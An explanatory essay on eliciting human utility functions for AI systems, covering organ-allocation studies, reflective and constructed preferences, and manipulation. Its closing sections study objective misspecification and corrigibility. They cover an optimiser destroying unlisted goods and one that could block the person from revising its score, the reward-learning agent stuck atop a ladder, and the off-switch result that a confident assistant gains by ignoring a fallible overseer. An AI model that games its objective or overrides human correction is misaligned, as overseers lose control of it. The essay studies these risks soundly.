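Zilberstein and colleagues conclude that the optimised policy is much better aligned with human values than the current one. But they calculated the scores with the elicited function itself, so the scores can't show that the function is right. When the assistant recommended flat G to the person who judges flats by their worse feature, it achieved the best available score on its own formula, though the person much preferred H. Similarly, the 0.95 shows only that the optimiser worked well on the elicited function.

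The ratios are also partly arbitrary, because a utility function has no natural zero. Adding 1 to every score would raise the current policy's share from 0.66 to 0.89. A better measure is how much of the gap between the current policy and perfect foresight each alternative closes. The simple rule closes 77% of it and the optimised policy 84%.

So most of the improvement needed no elicitation. With the average weights, about nine-tenths of the optimised policy's advantage over the current one comes from life-years alone. That advantage depends on statistical models of how long each patient would live with and without a transplant. The simple rule picks the patients with the largest predicted gains, and the simulation scores it using the same predictions, so overestimated gains inflate its score. The current policy doesn't choose patients this way, so its score isn't inflated by this effect.

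The elicited function struck a different balance between life-years and fairness. Compared with the simple rule, the optimised policy yielded 0.11 fewer life-years per heart but raised the transplant rate by 5.4 percentage points for patients from poor communities and by 3.3 points for those who are hard to match. This seems a good trade for almost anyone who cares about fairness. Someone who cared only about life-years and patients from poor communities would prefer the optimised policy if they gave those patients at least 7% of the weight. Ranking the two policies therefore doesn't require accurate weights, which is reassuring because their scores differ by only 0.011, a ninth of the margin in the most lenient accuracy test.

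The random test questions are weak evidence of how the function would perform under a more powerful optimiser. If the profiles were spread evenly, only about 3% of them scored above 0.9 on any outcome. An optimiser with more freedom could push the system towards such extremes, where an error in the linear formula would matter most. In this study, compatibility rules and the supply of hearts kept the policies away from extremes, but the current policy's 4.53 life-years is below the range used in the questions.

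The study shows that a fairly short interview can produce a function that predicts most of a person's choices between unfamiliar trade-offs, at least for people like these participants. It also shows that an optimiser can use the average of such functions to find a policy that holds up on months of data it wasn't trained on. It doesn't show whether the participants would endorse that policy. The researchers could have tested this by showing participants the unlabelled columns for the simple rule and the optimised policy and asking which they preferred, but they don't report doing so.

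### A more cautious use of elicited weights

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gave its elicited function a much smaller role. In a kidney exchange, patients who are medically incompatible with their willing donors swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the swaps that allow the most transplants. Often several sets of swaps tie for the most. Freedman and colleagues used people's preferences only to choose among these, so their system would never give up a transplant to favour a particular kind of patient. They hadn't asked anyone in their survey to compare different numbers of patients, so they thought it inappropriate to use the weights for that comparison.

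The researchers first asked 100 people which attributes should count. Age was the most common answer, though the instructions had mentioned it as an example. Another 289 people then compared eight invented patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, light or heavy drinkers, and either healthy or in remission from skin cancer. Each participant judged all 28 pairs, and the researchers fitted one logistic model to everyone's answers.

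They fitted it twice, once with a separate score for each patient and once with a weight for each of the three attributes. The heart study lacks this kind of comparison between formulas. The published table seems to list the attribute-based scores against the wrong patients, since the effects of age, drinking and cancer don't combine correctly as printed. Once the scores are matched to the right patients, both versions rank all eight in the same order. This agreement supports the simple formula for the group as a whole, though individuals could still have followed other rules.

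In simulations covering five years, the algorithm matched the most favoured type of patient nearly twice as often as the least favoured, while the overall share of patients matched stayed at about 62%. Nearly all the difference was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types. Freedman and colleagues also checked how much the exact scores mattered. The fitted scores were 1 for the top type of patient, 0.236 for the next and 0.003 for the last. Replacing them with evenly spaced scores from 1 to 0.993 in the same order made very little difference to who got a kidney, so in this limited role the function only had to get the order right.

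The order was a compromise between people who disagreed. In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), Freedman objects that a single set of scores always puts a light drinker ahead of an otherwise identical heavy drinker, even though some participants chose the heavy drinker. The objection also applies to the heart study, where the researchers tested each person's function but optimised the average. Freedman instead estimates how weights vary across the population and draws a new set for each patient–donor pair that joins the exchange.

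In simulations, this gave kidneys to patients who ranked higher, on average, in the preferences drawn for each donor's pair. But the algorithm had used those preferences to choose them, so this test is circular in the same way as the heart study's policy scores. In an independent test, new participants would judge the resulting matches.

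## Comparing the answers with what the person would want on reflection

A person's reflective preference is what they would prefer after more information, thought or experience. Their answers may not match it, so a utility function that predicts those answers perfectly can still lead to a choice they regret.

Suppose the person looking for a flat has a w of 0.5 and answers every question without error. The assistant correctly concludes that flat C is best for them. Before signing, they spend a month in flat A. They sleep properly for the first time in years, find they like reading on the train, and end the month with a w of 0.65. Flat A is now worth 0.72 to them and flat C 0.635. No further question about their preferences would have revealed this beforehand, because every truthful answer would have reflected a w of 0.5. The assistant could have asked them to predict how they would feel after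 a month in flat A, but they would have been guessing, because they hadn't lived there yet.

### Four possible targets

"What the person wants" could mean at least four things here, and they don't all lead to the same flat.

| Target | What the assistant would learn | w | Best flat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What they say | Asked to divide 100 points between quiet and the commute, they give quiet 70 | 0.70 | A |
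| What they choose | Their choices between pairs of flats | 0.50 | C |
| What they would say if informed and consistent | After reading that most people regret taking on a long commute, they care more about the commute | 0.35 | B |
| What they would endorse after experience | Their choices after a month in flat A | 0.65 | A |

The finding about commuters is invented, but information about people in general can easily lead someone away from what they would discover about themselves. Most elicitation methods try to learn what people choose, usually between hypothetical options. An assistant that tries to learn informed preferences has to decide what to tell the person before asking. To learn what they would endorse after experience, it has to wait for them to have that experience or predict how they will change.

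### The better-informed self

Philosophers have tried to say what makes a reflective preference better than an ordinary one. In 1986, Peter Railton proposed that what is good for you is what a fully informed version of you, free of reasoning errors, would want you to want in your actual situation. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would be hard for him to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

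The informed version gives advice about the actual person's life, which may differ from what the informed version would choose for itself. Someone who had learned to sleep through any noise might not care about a quiet flat, but would still recommend one to their earlier self, whom noise keeps awake.

Nobody can meet Railton's standard in an interview. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) relies on the weaker assumption that preferences formed closer to the ideal conditions deserve more weight. The paper acknowledges that this can fail, because a partial improvement in conditions doesn't always bring preferences closer to the ideal result. For example, reading about other commuters made the flat-hunter better informed, but it moved their w from 0.5 to 0.35, further from the 0.65 they reached by living in flat A.

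David Sobel objected in 1994 that it may be impossible for one person to have full information about all the lives they could lead. To know what a life is like, you may have to live it, and some lives depend on not knowing the alternatives. One of his examples is an Amish person who has never encountered the options the rest of society offers. If you tried that life while remembering all the others, you wouldn't experience it as she does. If you forgot the others first, you would have to recover all the memories at the end and compare the lives, and it isn't clear that anyone could do this from a single stable point of view.

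Connie Rosati added in 1995 that appreciating a life can require a particular character. A bold person may find a life exciting that a cautious person would find reckless, and nobody can be both bold and cautious at once. She also questioned why the fully informed person should have any authority, since someone who has absorbed all that information may be so different from you that their advice is like a stranger's.

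These objections are much weaker when someone is choosing between three flats. They could live in each for a month, remember all three and still be recognisably the same person. The objections are more serious for the ambitious kind of value learning, which requires judgements about ways of life that no one has tried.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a theory based only on preferences can't determine what counts as "full information" or an "error", so anyone who corrects preferences has to bring in judgements about human flourishing from outside. This seems right, because the assistant could tell the flat-hunter about noise and heart disease, the loneliness of long-distance commuters, or the view from the train, and its choice among these facts would influence which w it found.

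### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a similar standard for a powerful AI system, but applied it to humanity as a whole. The system would act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. He starts with a simple case in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, though he wouldn't say so if asked.

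Harder cases involve predicting how Fred himself would change. Yudkowsky describes three ways such a prediction can be unreliable. "Spread" means the person could develop in many different directions. "Muddle" means their wishes contradict one another. "Distance" is how far the result is from anything their present self would understand or agree with. The system should act where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and be more reluctant where they diverge. In the flat example, the distance is short, because the person would readily understand "you'll sleep better and won't mind the train", but the spread could still be large.

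An interview gives the starting point for this extrapolation but doesn't show how the person would develop, so the system needs a separate theory of how people change. It also needs to choose which improvements to make and in what order. Yudkowsky's answer is to extrapolate people as they would wish to be extrapolated. But people may have no settled view about that, or may disagree, and extrapolating their views on the method already requires a method.

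A person cannot easily check a system's prediction of what they would want on reflection. If they reject it, the prediction may be wrong, or they may not have done the reflecting yet.

### Different routes, different destinations

Railton's and Yudkowsky's accounts are both most useful if reflection reaches the same result whatever route it takes. For the flat-hunter, the result might depend on the route. A month in flat A takes their w from 0.5 to 0.65. Suppose a month in flat B would instead have taught them to sleep through the noise and enjoy having two extra hours every evening, lowering their w to 0.3, while a month in flat C would have left it at 0.5.

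| Where they spend the month | w afterwards | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat A | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.635 |
| Flat B | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Flat C | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Whichever flat the person tries, they end up thinking it is the best of the three, so the rule "choose what the person would endorse after experience" doesn't select one. Comparing how satisfied they would be doesn't help either, since A and B both end up worth 0.72, and any such comparison assumes a common utility scale for two versions of the person. An assistant that recommends which flat to try first partly decides what the person will want.

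Trying all three flats would remove some of this dependence, but the order might still matter. If the person could try them in several orders and always finished near the same w, the assistant would have good reason to trust the result. If not, it should probably tell them that the choice is partly about what sort of life they want to get used to, and leave the decision to them.

### When people see their own contradictions

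Experimenters can't give anyone full information, but they can show people that their answers conflict and see which ones they change. Leonard Savage was one of the first people to go through this. In 1952, Maurice Allais presented him with a version of the Allais problem, and Savage gave answers that violated his own theory. On reflection, he reversed one of them and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

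In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would do the same. They gave 29 people problems of this kind, showed them an argument against the position they had taken, and asked them to choose again. Violating the axiom remained the most common pattern. The sample was small and the stakes were imaginary, but the result suggested that many people reject the axiom even after hearing the case for it.

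*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) reached a different conclusion with a more elaborate design. The experimenters first used coloured circles to explain six rules of consistent choice, and asked participants whether they wanted each rule to make relevant choices for them. About 85% did. To check whether people would agree to anything, the experimenters also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A". Only about 10% accepted these.

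Participants then chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Those who had adopted a rule broke it as often as those who hadn't. Finally, participants saw on screen each conflict between their choices and a rule they had adopted, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or do neither.

| Rule | Violations | Changed their choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
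| Make the same choice when the question comes up again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| If you choose a lottery from three, also choose it from two of them | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Changing a part that both lotteries share doesn't change the choice | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Choose the lottery with the better chance of beating any given amount | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
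| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

In the remaining cases, people changed both or revised their choices in a way that still broke the rule.

When people resolved a conflict, they usually kept the rule and changed their choices, which suggests that they saw those choices as mistakes. But people may also leave a conflict alone without having thought it through and rejected the rule. The last rule in the table was the most popular of the six, and it is hard to see why anyone would want to break it, yet people left almost half of its violations unchanged. Fatigue may be part of the reason. In a version where declining a rule cost $1, participants left 33% of conflicts alone at their first opportunity to revise and 65% at their last.

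The opposite rules give a rough measure of how readily people go along with a rule they have accepted, even a silly one. Participants who had accepted an opposite rule and then broken it changed their choices to obey it 20% of the time and dropped the rule 35% of the time. So some of the 47% who revised in favour of the sensible rules may also have been going along with them.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the same data one rule at a time. They asked whether people revised their choices more often to fit the sensible rule than to fit its opposite. They found a robust difference for only two rules, transitivity and the rule about choosing from three lotteries or two. They then repeated the experiment for the latter with 451 new online participants and confirmed the original results, though with smaller effects.

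The negative finding for the rule about making the same choice again rests on a comparison with only seven violations of the opposite rule, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. The evidence is also weaker for independence than for transitivity. Bayle and colleagues point to recent experiments in which violations of independence persisted after people had read Savage's argument, as they did in Slovic and Tversky's study.

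This distinction matters for elicitation because any ranking of the flats requires transitivity, while the utilities an assistant infers from standard gambles also depend on independence. So reflection supports the ranking of the flats better than the differences in utility between them. Minimax regret can break the rule about choosing from three options or two. Advertising flat A could switch the recommendation from B to H, and many participants treated a similar reversal in their own choices as a mistake.

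### Making the conflict easier to see

Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to notice violations of the more complicated rules even when prompted. An experiment by Benjamin and colleagues gives this some support. They broke independence into six simpler principles and used only probabilities of 25% and 50%. One principle is that a person's choice shouldn't depend on whether a gamble is presented in two stages or as a single lottery, if the final odds are the same.

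The participants, 596 Cornell students, made imaginary investments for retirement, and 237 of them returned for a second session two to four weeks later. When two answers conflicted, the students saw both on one screen and said whether it made sense for them to be the same or different. They could then change either answer, both or neither. Among those who attended both sessions, inconsistent answers fell from 22.4% of the possible cases to 8.4%, and circular preferences fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

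The students revised conflicting answers 46.0% of the time, but when the experimenters asked about answers that already agreed, they revised only 1.9% of the time, so they weren't changing answers just because someone asked. They may still have guessed that the experimenters wanted consistency, since showing them two conflicting answers side by side hints at it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that experiments on whether axiom violations are mistakes all involve some kind of "education" or "preaching".

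Reconsidering made no difference for one of the six principles, the one about whether outcomes that can no longer happen should affect the choice. The students may have thought it was legitimate to care about what might have been.

Reconsideration also reduced the estimated variance of the random error in the answers by 70%. Benjamin and colleagues found no systematic change in how much risk the students wanted to take, though their estimates were imprecise. These results are encouraging for an interviewer because they suggest that showing people their contradictions mainly removes noise.

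But people can usually remove a contradiction in more than one way. Suppose someone prefers B to A, A to C, and C to B. No w fits all three answers. If they reverse the first answer, w must be above 5/9 and the best flat is A. If they reverse the second, w must be between 0.4 and 0.5 and the best flat is C. Reversing the third gives a consistent ranking, with B first and C last, but the linear formula can't represent it. The assistant should show the person the three answers and let them choose which one to reverse, rather than picking a reversal that fits its formula.

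Consistency is also a weak test of whether answers match what the person would want on reflection. The flat-hunter's preferences changed during the trial month in A, even though they were consistent both before and after it.

### Preferences that take shape during the interview

So far, the assistant has been looking for preferences that exist before it asks about them. In a 1991 paper subtitled "Is There Anything in There?", the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff questioned whether people have such preferences. At one extreme, he wrote, people have a ready answer to any clearly worded question, and at the other they have a few basic values and must work out everything else when asked. Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often build their preferences when asked, which would explain why their answers depend on the wording and on whether they are choosing or setting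 a price.

Choosing can also change what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. This complicates adaptive questioning, which tends to focus on close calls.

The assistant might ask someone who has never thought about quiet and commuting to choose between A and C, and happen to describe the commute first. The person might pick C, tell themselves that they would hate being on a train every evening, and answer the remaining questions accordingly. The interview would then end with w between 0.4 and 0.556 and a regret of zero for C. If the assistant described the noise first instead, the same person might pick A, find an equally good reason for it and end with w at 0.6. Either interview would look like a success, and test questions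 asked the same afternoon would confirm the preference the person had just formed.

Researchers can estimate the average size of this effect by varying the order across many people, but they cannot measure its size for one person, because anyone who repeats the interview has already been through it once.

The questioner also influences the result by deciding what to ask about. Edelman and colleagues point out that there are infinitely many possible comparisons, so the questioner needs some idea of what people might value. For example, to find out whether someone values integrity, the questioner would have to know to ask about keeping a promise under pressure or telling a painful truth.

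An interviewer's influence on the answers has limits. Someone who can't sleep with a fan on won't reason their way to a w of 0.1. A person's basic values probably limit which answers they can reach, and the interview affects which of those they settle on. If more than one of the flats could still be best within those limits, the assistant can't tell from the final answers how much its interview affected the result.

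### Telling a change of mind from manipulation

Suppose the assistant finds that the flat-hunter's w has moved from 0.5 to 0.65. Different histories can produce the same answers. The flat-hunter may have learned something from a month in flat A. They may be tired and choosing the quieter flat because noise is the easiest thing to compare. Or the assistant may earn a commission on A and have spent the month sending them alarming articles about noise.

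Keswani and colleagues faced this problem with participants whose kidney decisions changed between sessions. The choices alone didn't show why the decisions had changed, so the researchers recommend collecting people's reasons too.

It helps if the person has reasons for the change, but a manipulated person usually has reasons too. Two other tests are whether the beliefs behind the change are true and whether the person would still accept it after learning how it came about. The change caused by the month in flat A passes both. The change caused by the articles might pass the first if they were accurate but one-sided, but would probably fail the second once the person heard about the commission.

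The later self's approval isn't enough, because successful manipulation produces someone who approves, but relying only on the earlier self would rule out a lot of ordinary learning. A cautious rule is to require approval from both. Kanwal and Tran discuss a version by Carroll and colleagues, under which an AI system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference the person might come to have. If the flat-hunter already lives in C, moving to A is an improvement if w is 0.65 but not if it is 0.5, so the system must leave them where they are. Kanwal and Tran expect such a rule to recommend inaction in many real cases. That is a safe default when someone's preferences are changing, but it favours the status quo, perhaps without good reason.

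Edelman and colleagues want systems to distinguish changes that people would endorse after further deliberation from drift, outside pressure and manipulation. They argue that a preference ordering can't support this distinction, because it records that a person ranks A above C but not why. For example, someone who puts their career before their relationships has the same ordering whether they are ambitious or giving in to pressure.

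### Reflective dialogue

Some researchers have built reflection into the questioning itself. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, had a language model help people to work out what they meant by a value before it tried to apply that value for them. In their first study, 21 people judged whether a simulated farm worker was behaving respectfully as it picked apples among three others. The procedure had four steps:

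1. The system showed the person a varied set of examples and asked what was respectful or disrespectful about each.
2. The language model guessed which features they were relying on and suggested others they might consider. The person responded, and could go back and revise their judgements.
3. The system asked about the new example it was least sure how to classify.
4. A language model read the whole conversation and used it to judge further examples.

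Participants then labelled 50 examples. The reflective system agreed with their labels 68% of the time, compared with 59% for a similar system without the dialogue. Both figures give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident, and agreement was 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it.

The dialogue helped most when there was little data. It used four examples per person in the first study and six in the second. A small neural network trained on 30 of a person's own labels reached only 59% in the farm study but 79% in the car study, well above the reflective system.

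These scores also don't measure whether the dialogue improved anyone's judgement. Participants labelled the test examples after the conversation, and several said that the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. If the language model suggested that picking up litter was respectful and the person adopted the idea, the idea would appear in both the conversation and the labels. The system would become more accurate by predicting an opinion it had helped to create. Researchers could usefully compare labels that participants gave before the dialogue, after it and again a month later. If participants kept their revised view after forgetting the suggestions, that would be some evidence that the view was their own.

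### Asking which value is wiser

Another approach is to ask people to compare values instead of outcomes. To build the "moral graph" that Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed in 2024, a language model first interviews people about how an AI system should respond in a difficult situation. It tries to find out what they would pay attention to when deciding well, rather than collect slogans. Other participants then see pairs of values and say whether someone who moved from one to the other would have become wiser. Each value is a point on the graph and each such judgement is an arrow, so the system can look for the values that most arrows lead to.

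The flat-hunter might begin with "I want to get home quickly" and later say "I want evenings when I have energy for my children". If many people consider the later value a wiser version of the earlier one, the assistant has a reason to ask about energy in the evening, which the attributes for quiet and commute don't measure directly. Comparing values in this way can correct the list of attributes as well as their weights.

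*Full-Stack Alignment* generalises the idea to what Edelman and colleagues call "thick models of value", which record what a value is for and how it relates to other values. In one example, a user asks for help with their health, and the assistant works out that by "health" the user means vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. The researchers acknowledge that such models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

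Both proposals depend on people being able to recognise a wiser value, even one they haven't lived by. The experience that changed the flat-hunter's w might also change which value they considered wiser. Edelman and colleagues also want to separate values that most people would recognise as legitimate from tastes, fads and addictions. That would help with compulsive scrolling, but it gives the majority some authority over what counts as a value. Most people might see a strong liking for silence as a mere taste, even if it is central to the life of the person who has it.

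### Endorsement over time

Kanwal and Tran treat the person's preferences as something that an AI system changes as it acts, and propose limits on those changes. One limit concerns reflective endorsement. Let τ be everything that happens up to a time T, and let θ_T be the person's preferences at that time. The system may follow a plan only if

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where D measures how much the person, looking back, would have preferred an available alternative, and ε is the amount of dissatisfaction allowed. If the assistant had put the flat-hunter in C and their w had still risen to 0.65, they would wish they had 0.085 more utility. A limit of 0.1 permits this and a limit of 0.05 doesn't.

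Another rule limits how far and how fast the system may shift someone's preferences compared with a baseline, such as what would have happened without the system. If the flat-hunter's w would otherwise have stayed at 0.5, a month in flat A shifts it by 0.15. A limit of 0.1 would forbid the trial, even though that is how they discovered what suits them. It would also allow a manipulative assistant to shift w by 0.09. The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to whether it is legitimate, though a limit could still prevent the worst cases. A further rule against making the person's factual beliefs less accurate better distinguishes learning from deception.

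The framework is a sketch and doesn't include an experiment. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure dissatisfaction, how large the limits should be and which baseline to use. They say these are partly moral choices. It also matters when the person is asked, because someone might endorse flat A in June, after a month there, and regret it by January.

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to have people rate their chatbot conversations twice in everyday life. The extension asked for the second rating after an email suggested that the person might have acted on the conversation, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel. Over two weeks, eight people gave 71 pairs of ratings, with an average of 44 hours between the two ratings in a pair.

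They changed their rating of how much they trusted the response in 40 of the 71 cases, lowering it in 32 of them. Trust was the only one of the five tested dimensions that shifted by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.045), which is weak evidence given five tests and a small sample. About 69% of the recorded conversations were about homework, so the results may not apply to decisions like choosing a flat.

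The interviews suggest why people revised their ratings. One participant had confidently passed on the chatbot's description of a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy no longer existed. This person had discovered a factual error, but their values may not have changed. Gebreegziabher and colleagues don't treat either rating as the correct one. A later rating can reflect better information, but people can also rate good advice lower because bad luck led to a poor outcome.

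Asking again later works best when the person can still act on the new answer. The flat-hunter could take a short lease, and the assistant could repeat a few questions before the flat-hunter renews it. A woman choosing a prenatal test can't try each outcome before deciding. For decisions like hers, the assistant has to rely on what she can imagine and on what people who made the same choice say afterwards, although the choice has changed those people.

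## Letting an AI system optimise the fitted function

When the assistant only recommends a flat, the person can turn it down because the bedroom is damp, even if the fitted function has no term for damp. If the system signs the lease itself or designs a new flat, the person has no chance to refuse unless the system's designers build one in. The system can also search far more options than a person could view, and it picks whichever scores highest on the fitted function. An error in the function that hardly matters when an adviser ranks three flats can therefore determine the system's choice.

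### The option with the highest estimate

Suppose 1,000 flats are equally good for the person, and the assistant's estimates of their utility contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The flat with the highest estimate will look about 0.16 better than it is, because it is the one with the largest upward error. With three flats the figure is about 0.04, and with a million it is about 0.24. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

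Searching is still worthwhile if the flats' true utilities differ. If these also have a standard deviation of 0.05, the flat with the highest estimate among 1,000 is about 0.11 better than the average flat, but its estimated advantage is twice that. If the size of the errors is known, the assistant can correct for this by moving every estimate towards the average.

The correction is harder for a fitted utility function, because its errors aren't independent. If the assistant estimates w at 0.6 and the true value is 0.5, it overrates each flat by 0.1 times the difference between the flat's quiet and commute scores. It rates flat H correctly because H scores 0.55 on both, but it overrates flat E by 0.1 because E is silent and has a terrible commute. A wider search turns up more lopsided flats, so the choice depends more on the error in w.

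### An attribute missing from the formula

Suppose the assistant is designing a flat and has 1.5 units of budget to divide between quiet, location and daylight. The person's true utility is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. (This utility isn't on the scale from 0 to 1.) The assistant's formula has the right terms for quiet and location but leaves out daylight.

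| Quiet | Location | Daylight | Assistant's score | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 2.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 2.12 |
| 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 1.62 | 2.05 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.73 | 1.73 |

If the assistant starts from the first design and keeps improving the design's score, it ends with a flat that has no daylight. True utility rises at first, then falls, and most of the fall comes in the last step. Someone who checked the design halfway through would think the assistant was doing well.

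Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. In their model, more of every attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs, and the system's score covers only some of the attributes. If the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score is at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the system could give up a little of it to get more of one that is in the score.

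How much the person loses depends on how low the missing attribute can go. Daylight can't fall below zero, so the loss is only 0.31 compared with the first design. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can be as large as you like if a missing attribute can fall far enough, and if any sufficiently extreme change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. This holds whatever algorithm the system uses. They illustrate the model with a recommender system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, varied content and the community's well-being. When the system's score includes only the first two, overall utility rises, levels off and then drops. The same eventually happens with any other pair.

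The model assumes that the system can always get more of a listed attribute by giving up some of an unlisted one. Sometimes, though, the two increase together. If higher floors were both quieter and brighter, an assistant searching for quiet would also find daylight. But if it discovered that it could get more quiet by bricking up the windows, it would do so and block the daylight.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One forbids any change to the attributes missing from the score. With daylight fixed at 0.9, the first design already divides the remaining 0.6 units in the best way, so this rule prevents harm but leaves no room for improvement. It is also hard to apply, because the system has to avoid affecting things that nobody has listed.

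The other remedy is to let the person revise the score regularly. At the start, a little more quiet or a better location matters more to them than the daylight lost, so the two-attribute score is a good guide. Once all three amounts reach 0.5, the person should stop the assistant or change its score. This works only if the assistant doesn't waste resources and changes things slowly enough for the person to react. If it might destroy a lot of daylight for a tiny gain in quiet, the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately. The person must also be able to revise the score, but the assistant may be able to raise the old score further by preventing this.

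### Means mistaken for ends

A formula can also include something the person wants only because it leads to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, her assistant should cook more of them, but if she dislikes them and wants to be healthy, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

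Marklund and colleagues use a simple model to show that this confusion can do substantial harm, even though the system would still pursue things people consider useful. In the model, a system spends most of its time in a waiting state that gives no reward. From there it can enter an intermediate stage, where the reward is −1 per step, and then reach a goal that gives a large reward and returns it to the waiting state.

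Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 20 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. Repeating the cycle yields 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the learned reward function gives the intermediate stage a reward of 1, because people like to see the system get there. Under that function, staying in the stage forever yields 1 per step, while repeating the cycle yields only about 0.21. The system therefore stays, and the person loses 1 on every step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of this kind has the same effect if the goal's reward is large enough and the wait long enough. Their theorem covers only this three-state model, but they expect similar failures wherever the system can easily remain in a stage with negative true reward on the way to a rare reward.

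Comparisons of short clips can produce this confusion. The standard method assumes that people prefer the clip with more reward in it, but Knox and colleagues found in their delivery experiment that people also care about where a clip ends. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way and each clip is a single step long, the standard method learns how promising each state is and treats that as the state's reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of how promising a state is and its actual reward.

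Van Roy's *Reward Learning* (2025) describes an agent that learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from human comparisons. A player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and the agent stopped at the top of the ladder. One proposed solution is to use the same comparisons to estimate a state's reward and its promise of later reward separately, but even slightly confusing the two could still be enough to make the agent stop there.

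An AI assistant can ask whether a person wants something for itself or only for what it brings. Someone may want a short commute only to have free evenings. If the assistant could arrange their work, it might find them a job next door that keeps them there until ten at night. It could avoid this mistake by asking, "If your evenings were equally free either way, would you still want the shorter commute?"

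### Whether a roughly right function is any use

In the debate about imperfect utility functions around 2012, one suggestion was to keep such a function ready in case a Friendly AI had to be launched early, and to improve it later. Vladimir Nesov replied that an imperfect function was essentially arbitrary for this purpose. The reasoning was that people judge how close a function comes to their values by the futures they can imagine, whereas a powerful system chooses among all the futures it can bring about. If a future that nobody imagined scores slightly higher than the rest, the system will choose it, even if people would find it horrible.

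The reply was that even a roughly right function would rank survival above death, so optimising it would leave the world only somewhat worse than it could have been. People could also test the function before an AI system optimised it, and give a low ranking to any future they couldn't imagine.

Which side is right depends on how the fitted function is imperfect. Suppose the assistant designing the flat includes all three goods but gets their weights wrong, using 1.2, 1 and 0.8 when all three should be 1. It will choose amounts of about 0.70, 0.49 and 0.31, which are worth 2.09 to the person. The best possible design is worth 2.12, so a 20% error in two of the weights lowers the value by only 0.03, whereas leaving out daylight lowers it by 0.39.

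Tests are also better at finding wrong weights than missing attributes. If the test questions describe flats only by quiet and location, nobody will think to object that one of them has no windows. The suggestion about unimaginable futures has a similar weakness, because a future can be easy to imagine from its description and still contain something terrible that the description omits. Nesov's claim is therefore too strong if the formula is complete but has wrong weights, but much more plausible if the formula is missing attributes and the system optimises it hard enough.

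### Why uncertainty gives a system a reason to wait

Improving the function later requires a system that lets people correct it or switch it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, examine when a system would have a reason to do so. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a person to approve it or press the off switch. Let U be the utility of the plan to the person, compared with switching off, and let π(U) be the probability that the person approves it. The system's incentive to wait is

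E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the expected value. The first term is what the system expects from waiting, and the second is the better of acting and switching off.

Suppose the person lives in flat H, which is worth 0.55 to them, and the assistant is considering moving them to flat A. The assistant believes w is either 0.7, in which case the move gains 0.21, or 0.2, in which case the move loses 0.19. The table shows what the assistant expects from acting immediately and from waiting.

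| Probability that w is 0.7 | Act immediately | Wait for someone who never errs | Wait for someone who is wrong 10% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.130 | 0.168 | 0.147 |
| 99% | 0.206 | 0.208 | 0.187 |
| 100% | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.189 |

If a person never errs, an assistant that waits for them can't do worse than one that just acts, because they stop it exactly when its move would be a mistake. But the advantage of waiting shrinks to zero as the assistant becomes certain that its move is good. If the person is wrong 10% of the time, the assistant does better by ignoring them once it is more than about 89% sure. Ignoring the person isn't always bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

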